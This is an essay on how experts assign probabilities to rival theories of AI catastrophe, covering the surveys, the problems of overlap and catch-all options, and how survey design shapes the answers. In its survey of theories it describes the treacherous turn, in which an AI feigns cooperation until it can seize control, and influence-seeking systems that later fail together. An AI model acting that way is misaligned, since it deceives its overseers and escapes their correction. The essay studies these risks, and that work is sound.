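# Eliciting expert probabilities for rival theories of AI catastrophe

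## What it means to put probabilities on theories of AI catastrophe

Many people who study artificial intelligence think that it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A person's overall probability for that outcome is called their P(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports published values ranging from practically zero, given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In more detailed exercises, organisers present several theories of AI catastrophe, each explaining how AI would cause the catastrophe, and ask experts to divide their probability among them. Surveys also call these theories scenarios or threat models.

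Suppose that two researchers both give a P(doom) of 10%. One fears that AI systems with goals their makers never intended will take control away from humans. The other finds such a takeover far-fetched and fears that AI will push the great powers into a war from which civilisation never recovers. The first would spend a safety budget on methods for giving AI systems the right goals, and the second would spend it on arms control. A convincing proof that AI systems do what their makers intend would remove most of the first researcher's worry but little of the second's. In a 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, the median P(doom) was about 10%, but the blog Astral Codex Ten remarked in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that people in the field had no unified picture of what would go wrong.

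People who give the same probability of doom may disagree about what counts as doom, as well as what would cause it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes, which are extinction; a collapse that destroys any viable future for civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in material comfort but have lost all meaningful say over where civilisation is going. In an informal forum poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 respondents said disempowerment was not doom. The poll is too small to prove much about experts, but it does show that people use the term differently. *Stop talking about p(doom)* adds that speakers often leave their conditions unstated. For example, the probability that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a different quantity from the probability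 that everyone dies.

Some figures cover only one theory. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. This is not equivalent to someone else's P(doom) of 10%, because a total based on Carlsmith's figure would also have to add the risks from war, misuse and everything after 2070.

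### The main theories

Six theories recur in the literature. The oldest is rapid takeover by one system. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines able to improve themselves would soon leave human intelligence far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, identified this "intelligence explosion" as the source of the danger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how the takeover might happen, through what he called the treacherous turn. While the AI is weak it cooperates, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter, so its makers trust it more. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and reshapes the world to suit its goals. By "strong enough" Bostrom means that it has a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead sufficient for complete world domination. *A Model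 of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) adopts his definition.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described two pictures of failure as alternatives to a surprise coup by one malicious machine, which he thought unlikely. In one, many systems seek influence and then fail together. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because that is how it gets influence. Such systems make themselves useful for years. Then, after a shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems fail, their failure sets off others, and humans cannot recover control.

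*What failure looks like* describes Christiano's other theory, a gradual loss of control with no such moment, caused by the pursuit of measurable proxies. It is easier to train a machine to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise a company's profits than its value to customers. People do get richer for a while, but as AI takes over more of the work of steering society, the proxies diverge from what people wanted, and human reasoning becomes too weak to correct them.

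In the theory of AI-driven war, humans fight one another, and AI either causes the war or makes it escalate out of control. The usual reference is Dafoe (2018), *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a set of slides, Dafoe describes some of the ways this could happen. Automated systems could escalate a crisis on their own, or AI-assisted intelligence, cyberattacks and drones could expose a country's nuclear forces to a disarming first strike. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, argues more broadly that very fast technological progress would remove some of the conditions that now keep the peace.

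In theories of deliberate misuse, people cause a catastrophe with AI that works exactly as they wish, so the theories require neither a disobedient AI nor a conflict between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. In some versions, the user is instead a dictatorship that uses AI to monitor dissent and suppress it permanently.

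The newest of the six theories is slow, cumulative disempowerment, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. If AI replaces people in most roles, that dependence ends. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to represent its citizens. This can happen without any AI plotting or any sudden jump in ability. The account resembles Christiano's story about proxies, but here institutions drift because they no longer need people, even where nobody has picked a bad measure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related theory in which small disruptions gradually wear down society's resilience until one critical event causes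 an abrupt collapse.

The choice among these theories matters in practice. Methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are the main remedy against a takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment.

### Probability as degree of belief

The probabilities in these exercises are degrees of belief, since nobody can rerun this century many times and count the catastrophes. A person who says 10% is as confident that the event will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball, without looking, from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this meaning of probability with the objective one, which is how often something actually happens over many repetitions.

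Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability. If two theories exclude each other, a person who gives each of them a 60% probability, assuming a catastrophe has happened, has made a mistake whatever the facts are. Beliefs that obey the rules are called coherent. They are useful because, as Cosmos Institute explains, one can multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and compare courses of action on a common scale. But coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong, and the usual check, comparing many forecasts with what later happened, is mostly unavailable for this subject. Scoring forecasts may even reward the wrong answer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, pass on a warning that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus can safely predict that humanity will survive, since their points will not matter if everybody dies.

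### Three quantities that people confuse

"How likely is the war theory?" can mean three things.

The probability assigned to a theory of AI catastrophe can be the probability that its causal claims are true, for example that AI weakens the restraints that keep great powers from fighting. Those claims may be true even if no catastrophe ever happens. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* allows for this in the case of takeover, since it assumes that the existence of an AI with a decisive strategic advantage is not yet a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that the initial failure, its spread, the breakdown of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

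The probability assigned to a theory can also mean how likely it is that a catastrophe will happen the way the theory describes. This requires the theory's causal claims to be true and the chain of events to run to its end. If C is an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and Tᵢ is the statement that theory i correctly explains how it comes about, this probability is P(C and Tᵢ). It can't be larger than the probability that the causal claims are true, and it may be far smaller.

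We can also ask experts to assume the catastrophe happened and judge how likely each theory is to explain it. This is the conditional probability P(Tᵢ | C), where the bar means "given".

Two formulas connect these quantities with P(doom), which is P(C):

P(C) = P(C and T₁) + P(C and T₂) + … + P(C and Tₙ) = Σ P(C and Tᵢ)

P(Tᵢ | C) = P(C and Tᵢ) / P(C)

The sum is correct only if the theories form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every possibility. An "other" option covers whatever the listed theories leave out, but overlap is harder to remove, and the six theories above partly overlap.

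Here are invented figures for the two researchers with a P(doom) of 10%.

| Researcher | Theory | Causal claims are true | Leads to catastrophe: P(C and Tᵢ) | Conditional probability, given C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Takeover by misaligned AI | 35% | 7% | 70% |
| First | AI-driven war | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| First | All other theories | – | 2% | 20% |
| Second | Takeover by misaligned AI | 20% | 1% | 10% |
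| Second | AI-driven war | 40% | 6% | 60% |
| Second | All other theories | – | 3% | 30% |

Each researcher's entries in the fourth column add up to 10%, and dividing them by 10% gives the fifth column. The first researcher finds the causal claims of the war theory more plausible than those of the takeover theory (50% against 35%), but she thinks takeover is seven times as likely to be the explanation of a catastrophe. These judgments are consistent because she sees a 1 in 5 chance that an existential catastrophe follows by the takeover route if the claims about misaligned AI are true, and only a 1 in 50 chance that one follows by the war route if the claims about war are true. If an interviewer asked her only which theory she found more likely, she could give either answer.

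The breakdown also shows which disagreement is worth discussing. The two are fairly close on whether AI weakens the restraints on war, with her at 50% and him at 40%. They differ more on what happens next, where his figure is 15% (6 divided by 40) and hers is 2%. The crux, the question whose answer would change someone's view, is therefore whether humanity could recover from such a war, and much of what they might say about deterrence wouldn't help answer it.

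Conditional probabilities can mislead too, because they don't measure the overall level of risk. A sceptic who put takeover at 0.7%, war at 0.1% and everything else at 0.2% would have a P(doom) of 1% but the same conditional probabilities as the first researcher. The conditional probability of one route can also change when the estimated risk from that route has not. Suppose better training methods halve the first researcher's figure for catastrophe by takeover, from 7% to 3.5%, and don't change her figures for the other routes. Her P(doom) falls to 6.5%, and the conditional probability of war rises from 10% to about 15%, even though she thinks war is no more dangerous than before.

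Growiec and Prettner's published model has the same structure. In it, P(doom) is the sum of the probabilities of two paths, both of which begin with an AI takeover. In one, the AI has the wrong goals from the outset. In the other, its goals are right at first but later go wrong, and nobody can correct them. The model has four components, namely that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is misaligned, and that it cannot be corrected. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of these components and chose illustrative values. With every component at 50%, P(doom) is about 19%. With arrival certain, takeover and misalignment at 30% each, and failure of correction at 50%, it is about 20%. The totals are nearly equal, but calculating the two paths separately shows that wrong goals from the outset account for two thirds of the risk in the first case and less than half in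 the second. Growiec and Prettner stress that scenarios with the same P(doom) are not equivalent, because they differ in economic growth and human welfare.

### Where formal elicitation came from

Expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgements as probabilities or other estimates, is older than the worry about AI. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the United States Air Force, asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. No such war had taken place, so there were no data to use. The experts answered separately over several rounds, and between rounds they received information drawn from the group's answers. This procedure became the Delphi method. Severe reactor accidents were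 also too rare for their frequency to be estimated from operating records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore convened panels of specialists for its study of five American power plants, published in 1990, to give probabilities for such things as the pressure at which a containment building would fail.

In both cases somebody had to decide before the data could arrive, and the decision would rest on expert opinion whether or not anyone wrote that opinion down. A formal procedure at least puts the same fixed question to every expert and leaves a record that others can criticise. The same reasoning applies to AI, but the reactor engineers could test pumps, valves and samples of concrete, and use judgement only for the gaps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of existential risk from AI rely heavily on theoretical arguments and on reasoning about unprecedented scenarios,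 and there is no standard method for calculating P(doom).

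## Surveys that ask which theory would explain a catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people working on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of several explanations. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* summarises the answers. No later survey seems to have put the same question to a similar group, so this one remains the main evidence on how experts divide their probability among theories. The respondents answered a few months after OpenAI published GPT-3 and two years before it released ChatGPT, so their views may have changed since.

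### The question in 2020

The three organisers invited 135 researchers, some independent and the others at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) replied. Before the launch, about ten testers thought aloud on a call while filling in the form, so that the organisers could find confusing questions.

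Respondents saw five scenarios and a catch-all, "other scenarios". The organisers chose the five because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussion.

| Scenario | What happens | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | None |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Several AI systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence, then fail catastrophically; humans die out or lose all influence over the future | None |
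| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure; humans permanently lose some influence over the future | Cases where either of the first two also happens |
| War | Humans fight a war that AI has made worse, and the catastrophe would not have happened without AI | None |
| Misuse | Someone causes the catastrophe by misusing AI on purpose | Misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI |

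The third column removes some of the overlap between scenarios. Several respondents pointed out that some remained.

The organisers also defined the catastrophe very broadly, to include any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, even one in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. This definition covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if it had been built in time. The organisers intended to include such cases, but later conceded that they should have made this clear in the instructions, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Respondents who counted them had a reason to give more probability to "other scenarios" than those who didn't, even if they all agreed about everything AI might do.

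### Similar averages, different people

Respondents gave the five named scenarios similar probabilities on average, with medians between 10% and 12.5% and means between 15% and 18%. They gave "other scenarios" a higher probability, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%.

A tie like this could arise because each respondent finds the theories about equally likely, or because respondents strongly favor different theories and their answers average out. The 2020 respondents were somewhere in between. An even split over six options would give each about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. 64% gave 10% or less to at least three, which leaves at least 70% for the other three if a person's answers total 100%. 51% put two or more scenarios at 5% or below. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

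The organisers measured the spread with the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between an individual answer and the mean answer. It was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points for all six options. To help readers interpret this, they worked out what complete polarisation would look like. Suppose the respondents formed six equal camps, each giving 100% to its own option and 0% to the rest. The mean for every option would then be 16.7%. One respondent in six would be 83.3 points away from that mean, and the other five would be 16.7 points away:

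(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points

The real figures are between a third and two thirds of that, so the respondents disagreed a good deal without forming sealed camps.

The interquartile range, the gap between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, was between 15 and 31 points. For "Superintelligence" it ran from 5% to 20%. This measure is less useful for detecting camps, because in the imaginary case of six complete camps, five sixths of the respondents would answer 0% for any given option and the interquartile range would be zero.

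Some of the spread may be noise. The organisers asked respondents how certain they were of their answers, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be of the odds on a fair die), and the median reply was 2. A person that unsure might write 5% one week and 15% the next without having learned anything. Asking the same people twice would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

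### Did the answers have to total 100%?

The published means add up to more than 100%. The total is at least 103% (four named scenarios at 15%, one at 18% and "other" at 25%) and at most 112% (four named scenarios at 18%, one at 15% and "other" at 25%). If every respondent had rated all six options and made them total 100%, the means would also have totalled 100%. Rounding could explain the excess only if the total was 103% and the organisers had rounded all six means up by half a point.

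Clarke, Carlier and Schuett mention no rule that answers had to total 100%. They asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, as one of them explained in a comment on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. That instruction is enough to explain why the mean estimates total more than 100%. For example, suppose there are three options and two invented respondents, Ann and Ben. Ann gives 20% to takeover, 20% to war and 60% to "other". Ben has never thought much about war, so he leaves it blank and gives 60% to takeover and 40% to "other". Each respondent's answers total 100%, but the means are 40% for takeover, 20% for war (Ann's answer alone) and 50% for "other", which total 110%.

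The respondents also picked their probabilities from a list instead of typing them in, because the organisers thought people reason poorly about very small probabilities. Picking from a list makes it harder to hit an exact total, so the excess doesn't prove that anyone's beliefs were incoherent. Outsiders can't check the individual answers because the organisers promised respondents that nobody else would see them.

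The six means are not a single distribution over theories. Each may describe a slightly different set of people, and rescaling them to total 100% would not change that. The one-hour rule may also have raised some means. People are more likely to spend an hour on a scenario they already take seriously, so those who thought a theory too silly to study may have left it blank when they would otherwise have answered 1%. The medians are not a distribution either, since they total between 72.5% and 80%. Medians need not total 100% even when every individual's answers do.

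### Movement away from the sudden takeover

In three of the five scenarios, misaligned AI systems take control of the future. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50% and the other half to war, misuse and "other scenarios". Most public argument at the time was about misaligned systems. The "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, but its average probability was no higher than theirs.

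Most respondents (69%) also said that their estimate for "Superintelligence" was lower than in their first year in the field. The organisers warned against reading this as a rejection of the argument for a rapid takeover. A respondent might still accept the premises but now think that some other catastrophe was more likely to happen first. By the organisers' account, almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Respondents who entered the field before then had few rival theories to choose from, and may have lowered their estimate as the list grew, without finding a flaw in the original theory. The 69% figure also relies on memory, since nobody had recorded what respondents believed when they started.

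*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports some results that the organisers left out of their summary. The median respondent put the probability of an AI catastrophe within fifty years at about 5%, or about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. Individual estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents tended to worry slightly more about the scenarios closest to their own work. Those in government and policy rated war and misuse higher, while those in technical research rated the failures of misaligned systems higher. The difference seems to have been about 15% against 10%, which is small in absolute terms but larger than the gaps between the average scores of the named scenarios. A panel with more policy people could therefore have produced a different ranking.

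### Probabilities for causes that overlap

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (about 38%) answered. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. He did not ask respondents to assume a catastrophe in either case. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

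These are absolute probabilities, and they can't be added, because a single disaster may have both causes. One respondent answered 20% and 90%, which would total 110%, and explained that safety research was only one of many things that had to go right. Another put the first cause slightly above the second, at 73% and 70%, reasoning that some AI problems besides misalignment also have technical solutions. Readers also can't tell from Bensinger's figures what his respondents thought of war or misuse, because his questions cover these only if a respondent counted them under one of the two causes.

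In the 2020 survey, the median P(doom) was about 10%, and the median respondent gave misaligned AI half of the probability conditional on a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives roughly 5% for a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Bensinger's median for AI systems not doing what their deployers intended was 30%, six times as high, even though he asked only nine months later and approached several of the same organisations. Multiplying medians is crude, but that alone hardly explains a sixfold difference.

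The wording may account for part of the gap. "Drastically less than it could have been" could describe either ruin or a splendid future that could have been better still, and one respondent said he tried to answer somewhere between the two. But the 2020 definition also allowed for a future that falls short, so the two surveys were fairly close on this point. People with high estimates may also have been more likely to reply. Bensinger noted that some respondents had followed an online discussion in which he argued for high probabilities, and that they may have shifted their answers towards his. No group answered both sets of questions, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

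Bensinger had also published a prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and worked on safety or strategy, 11 (58%) did so. Bensinger worked at one of the five and still misjudged his colleagues' opinions, which is a modest argument for asking people instead of relying on a general impression of the field.

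MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a larger exercise, a Delphi process in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those 18 probabilities total at least 180%, which is coherent because several of the outcomes could happen in the same five years. When the experts assumed that society would take practical measures against the risks, they still put five kinds above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

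Theories of AI catastrophe propose causes, but most of these headings describe only a harm. A misaligned AI, a state at war or a criminal gang could each carry out a devastating cyberattack, and the 2020 survey would put each case under a different scenario. So a high figure for "weapons and cyberattacks" is compatible with almost any division of probability among the theories.

### Agreement and priorities

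Field's survey, published in 2025, asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, not to give probabilities for theories. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two thirds were academics and only about 9% were AI safety researchers, so they were very different from the 2020 group. For example, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

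Field also wanted to know which accounts of the danger experts find convincing. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated how plausible and convincing it was. The texts were an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI systems with the wrong goals, a warning by Bill Joy that was mostly about other technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, and, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't discuss existential risk. Russell's excerpt got the best ratings. But the texts differed in author, tone and subject as well as theory, so the ratings don't show which theory the readers believed. The readings had little effect on participants' opinions. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final third of the survey.

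In Field's survey, participants who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could switch them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who expected AI systems to have self-preservation drives tended to say that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field describes these as two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

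The evidence for camps is a set of correlations between statements, which do not show that each expert belongs to one camp or the other. Field reports that 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have held views from both camps.

People who regard AI as a tool rather than an agent have little reason to fear a takeover, but they can consistently fear a war fought with AI or a dictatorship that relies on it. Some participants expressed such views when Field asked about the biggest misconception in the debate. One objected that people trace catastrophe to rogue AI and overlook harms to society that accumulate slowly. Another thought the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically. The nine statements did not cover these views. A question about conditional probabilities would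 have distinguished these two participants from colleagues who saw no danger at all.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Of the participants, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to say that the risks are overstated. However, the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

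In February 2026, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees whether various causes of catastrophe deserved more or less of the community's resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Among the 59 people who allowed their answers to be published, takeover by humans using AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. These scores don't show which theory attendees thought more likely, because someone could think misaligned AI the greatest danger and still believe that it already received enough resources. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, and those who expected this later leaned towards spending less. The attendees also gave a median probability of 25% for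 human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but that question did not mention AI, and nobody asked them to divide the 25% among causes.

### Mass deaths and smaller disasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a series of surveys that puts forecasting questions to AI experts, to members of the public and to superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the main results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). One question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. With today's population that means over 800 million deaths. The panel answered for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best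 humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve up to 2030. Like the 2020 question, this one is conditional, but the condition is a speed of progress rather than a catastrophe that has already happened. The answers therefore show how much more dangerous the experts think a fast-moving world would be, but not what they think would go wrong in it. Forecasters explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which would apply under almost every theory.

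The panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute then divided each respondent's probability for AI-related catastrophe by their probability for catastrophe from any cause. By that measure, the median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one.

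These shares depend on what a respondent counts as an AI catastrophe. Forecasters who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave low shares treated the other dangers as substantial on their own. Two people could agree on how likely a nuclear war is and how much automated systems would contribute to it, but still give different answers because only one of them counts the war as an AI catastrophe. The institute's published summary uses both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related". A war between humans that AI made worse would be AI-related but might not count as directly caused by AI.

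LEAP's closest equivalent to a ranking of theories concerns much smaller events. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure as likely causes. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

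This ranking can't be applied to existential catastrophe. A software fault in a power grid could easily kill 50 people, but it is very hard to see how it would end human history. The order of causes may well reverse as the threshold rises, because societies usually recover from the most common accidents. Takeover by a misaligned AI is not among the leading causes, but even a forecaster who thought it the most likely route to extinction might leave it out here, expecting dozens of ordinary accidents to happen first. The ranking also shows how often forecasters expected each cause, not how they would divide 100% among the causes.

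Both LEAP questions are about physical or financial damage, so they don't cover theories in which nobody has to die. An expert who was certain that humanity would gradually and peacefully lose control of its institutions could consistently answer 0% to the question about mass deaths. Another question comes closer. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. But a country can become authoritarian and later recover, and theories of permanent dictatorship depend on the claim that AI would make recovery impossible.

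## Drawing up the list of theories

When experts divide 100% among theories of AI catastrophe, the list has to be a partition, meaning that its options are exclusive (no catastrophe fits two) and exhaustive (every catastrophe fits somewhere). If the options overlap, an expert may count the same imagined catastrophe twice and end up with more than 100%. If the list omits some catastrophes, the expert has to assign their probability to options that don't fit them.

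### Catastrophes that fit two theories

Theories of AI catastrophe overlap because they describe different parts of a chain of causes. Takeover theories are about the AI system's goals, the war theory is about how people die, and misuse theories are about what the users intended. One event can have all of these features. A misaligned AI might provoke two states into a nuclear war to weaken both. A criminal gang might release an AI agent to steal money, lose control of it, and so start a takeover. In the 2020 survey, the provoked war could count as both "Superintelligence" and war, and the gang's agent as both "Superintelligence" and misuse.

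Other lists have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* gives four scenarios: malign AI agents taking control, AI empowering people with bad goals, accidents with powerful new technology, and destructive competition. A single AI-designed weapon could lead to any of the last three, depending on whether someone uses it out of malice, by mistake or under pressure from a rival.

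An organiser can set a rule for classifying catastrophes that fit more than one theory, but the choice of rule affects the experts' answers. Suppose an expert imagines 100 AI catastrophes and thinks that 30 would involve only a takeover by misaligned AI, 20 only war, 15 only misuse, and 15 something else. Another 10 would be wars that a misaligned AI provoked, and the last 10 would be takeovers that began with misuse.

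| Rule for mixed cases | Misaligned AI | War | Misuse | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: count every theory that fits | 50 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 120 |
| War and misuse exclude cases with misaligned AI | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| Count only the first sufficient cause | 40 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Count only the last cause | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

The expert believes the same things in every row, but the figure for war varies between 20 and 30 and the figure for misuse between 15 and 25.

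Exclusion clauses ("excluding cases where...") are the simplest fix for overlapping theories, and the 2020 organisers used two of them. But these clauses favour whichever theory keeps the mixed cases. Readers who see only the headings will also misread the result, since "war" now means war without misaligned AI. Experts, meanwhile, have to subtract the excluded cases in their heads and may forget to do so.

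Under the rule of the first sufficient cause, experts credit the earliest event that made the catastrophe practically certain. The table assumes that the AI's provocation was enough to bring about the war and that the gang's release of the agent was enough to bring about the takeover. If the authorities could still have stopped the agent a week later, the case would move from misuse to misaligned AI. This rule suits people who want to know where to intervene, but experts must judge what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult. The rule also fits gradual disempowerment badly, because no single event in that theory makes the outcome certain. A slow process can also lose credit to a faster one. If humans are on course to lose all influence by 2090 but a misaligned AI kills everyone in 2050, experts credit the takeover, even if the slower theory was accurate.

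The organiser could instead make "a war provoked by misaligned AI" a separate option. That removes the ambiguity but lengthens the list, which has effects of its own.

### What "other" stands for

Organisers usually add a catch-all option for every theory the list doesn't name, because rules about overlap don't make a list exhaustive. In the 2020 survey, respondents gave this option, "other scenarios", more probability than any named theory. Some described their scenarios in comments, and most of these had no public write-up.

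The catch-all is a strange thing to assign a probability to, because nobody can say what it predicts. Normally, evidence raises the probability of theories that led us to expect it and lowers the probability of those that didn't. Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount:

P(Tᵢ | E) = P(E | Tᵢ) × P(Tᵢ) / Σ P(E | Tⱼ) × P(Tⱼ)

Here E is the evidence, and the sum at the bottom runs over all the options, including the catch-all. Suppose an expert, assuming throughout that a catastrophe will happen, gives takeover 40%, war 40% and "other" 20%. Ten years then pass in which no AI system resists being switched off. She had thought this 20% likely if the takeover theory was right and 80% likely if the war theory was right. To update, she also needs to say how likely it was if the right theory is one that nobody has thought of. If she says 80%, her new figures are 14% for takeover, 57% for war and 29%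 for "other". If she says 10%, they are 19%, 76% and 5%. She has no basis for choosing between these answers, so she can't tell whether the evidence should raise or lower her probability for "other".

War is four times as likely as takeover in both cases, though, because the unknown number cancels when one compares two named theories. In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended that scientists make only such comparisons and leave out the catch-all. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, worked out two ways to reason with an incomplete list. One can keep the catch-all and treat its probability and predictions as unknowns, or drop it and state every result as conditional on the theories named so far. A survey using the second approach would report that experts think war four times as likely as takeover, and would report separately how likely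 they think it is that the truth is not on the list.

One way to judge how large that last figure should be is to look at a field's record of overlooking theories, even though nobody can examine the missing theories themselves. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the right rivals. He found that they repeatedly had not, and he calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity without considering alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well and that later biologists took seriously.

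The probability of "other" should probably not be small, since most of the rivals to rapid takeover became prominent only a few years before the 2020 survey. Some of the additions divide up older worries, so counting them overstates how much the early researchers missed. Critics of Stanford reply that far more people are searching for alternatives in modern science than in Darwin's time. That reply is weak here, because the invitation list of leading AI risk researchers in 2020 had only 135 names. If they all overlook the same possibility, averaging their answers won't reveal it.

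### How the list changes the answers

People tend to give too little weight to what is missing from a list, even when they know what it is. The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which used diagrams that engineers draw to organise the possible causes of a failure into branches. College students saw a diagram for a car that won't start and estimated how many of every 100 failures to start each branch would cause. Their answers had to total 100.

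Some students saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named branches, along with "all other problems" and a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have been high enough to cover the three missing branches too, but they were much too low, according to figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same three researchers. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made a similar mistake.

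| Who answered | Branches they saw | Given to "all other problems" | Consistent with the full tree |
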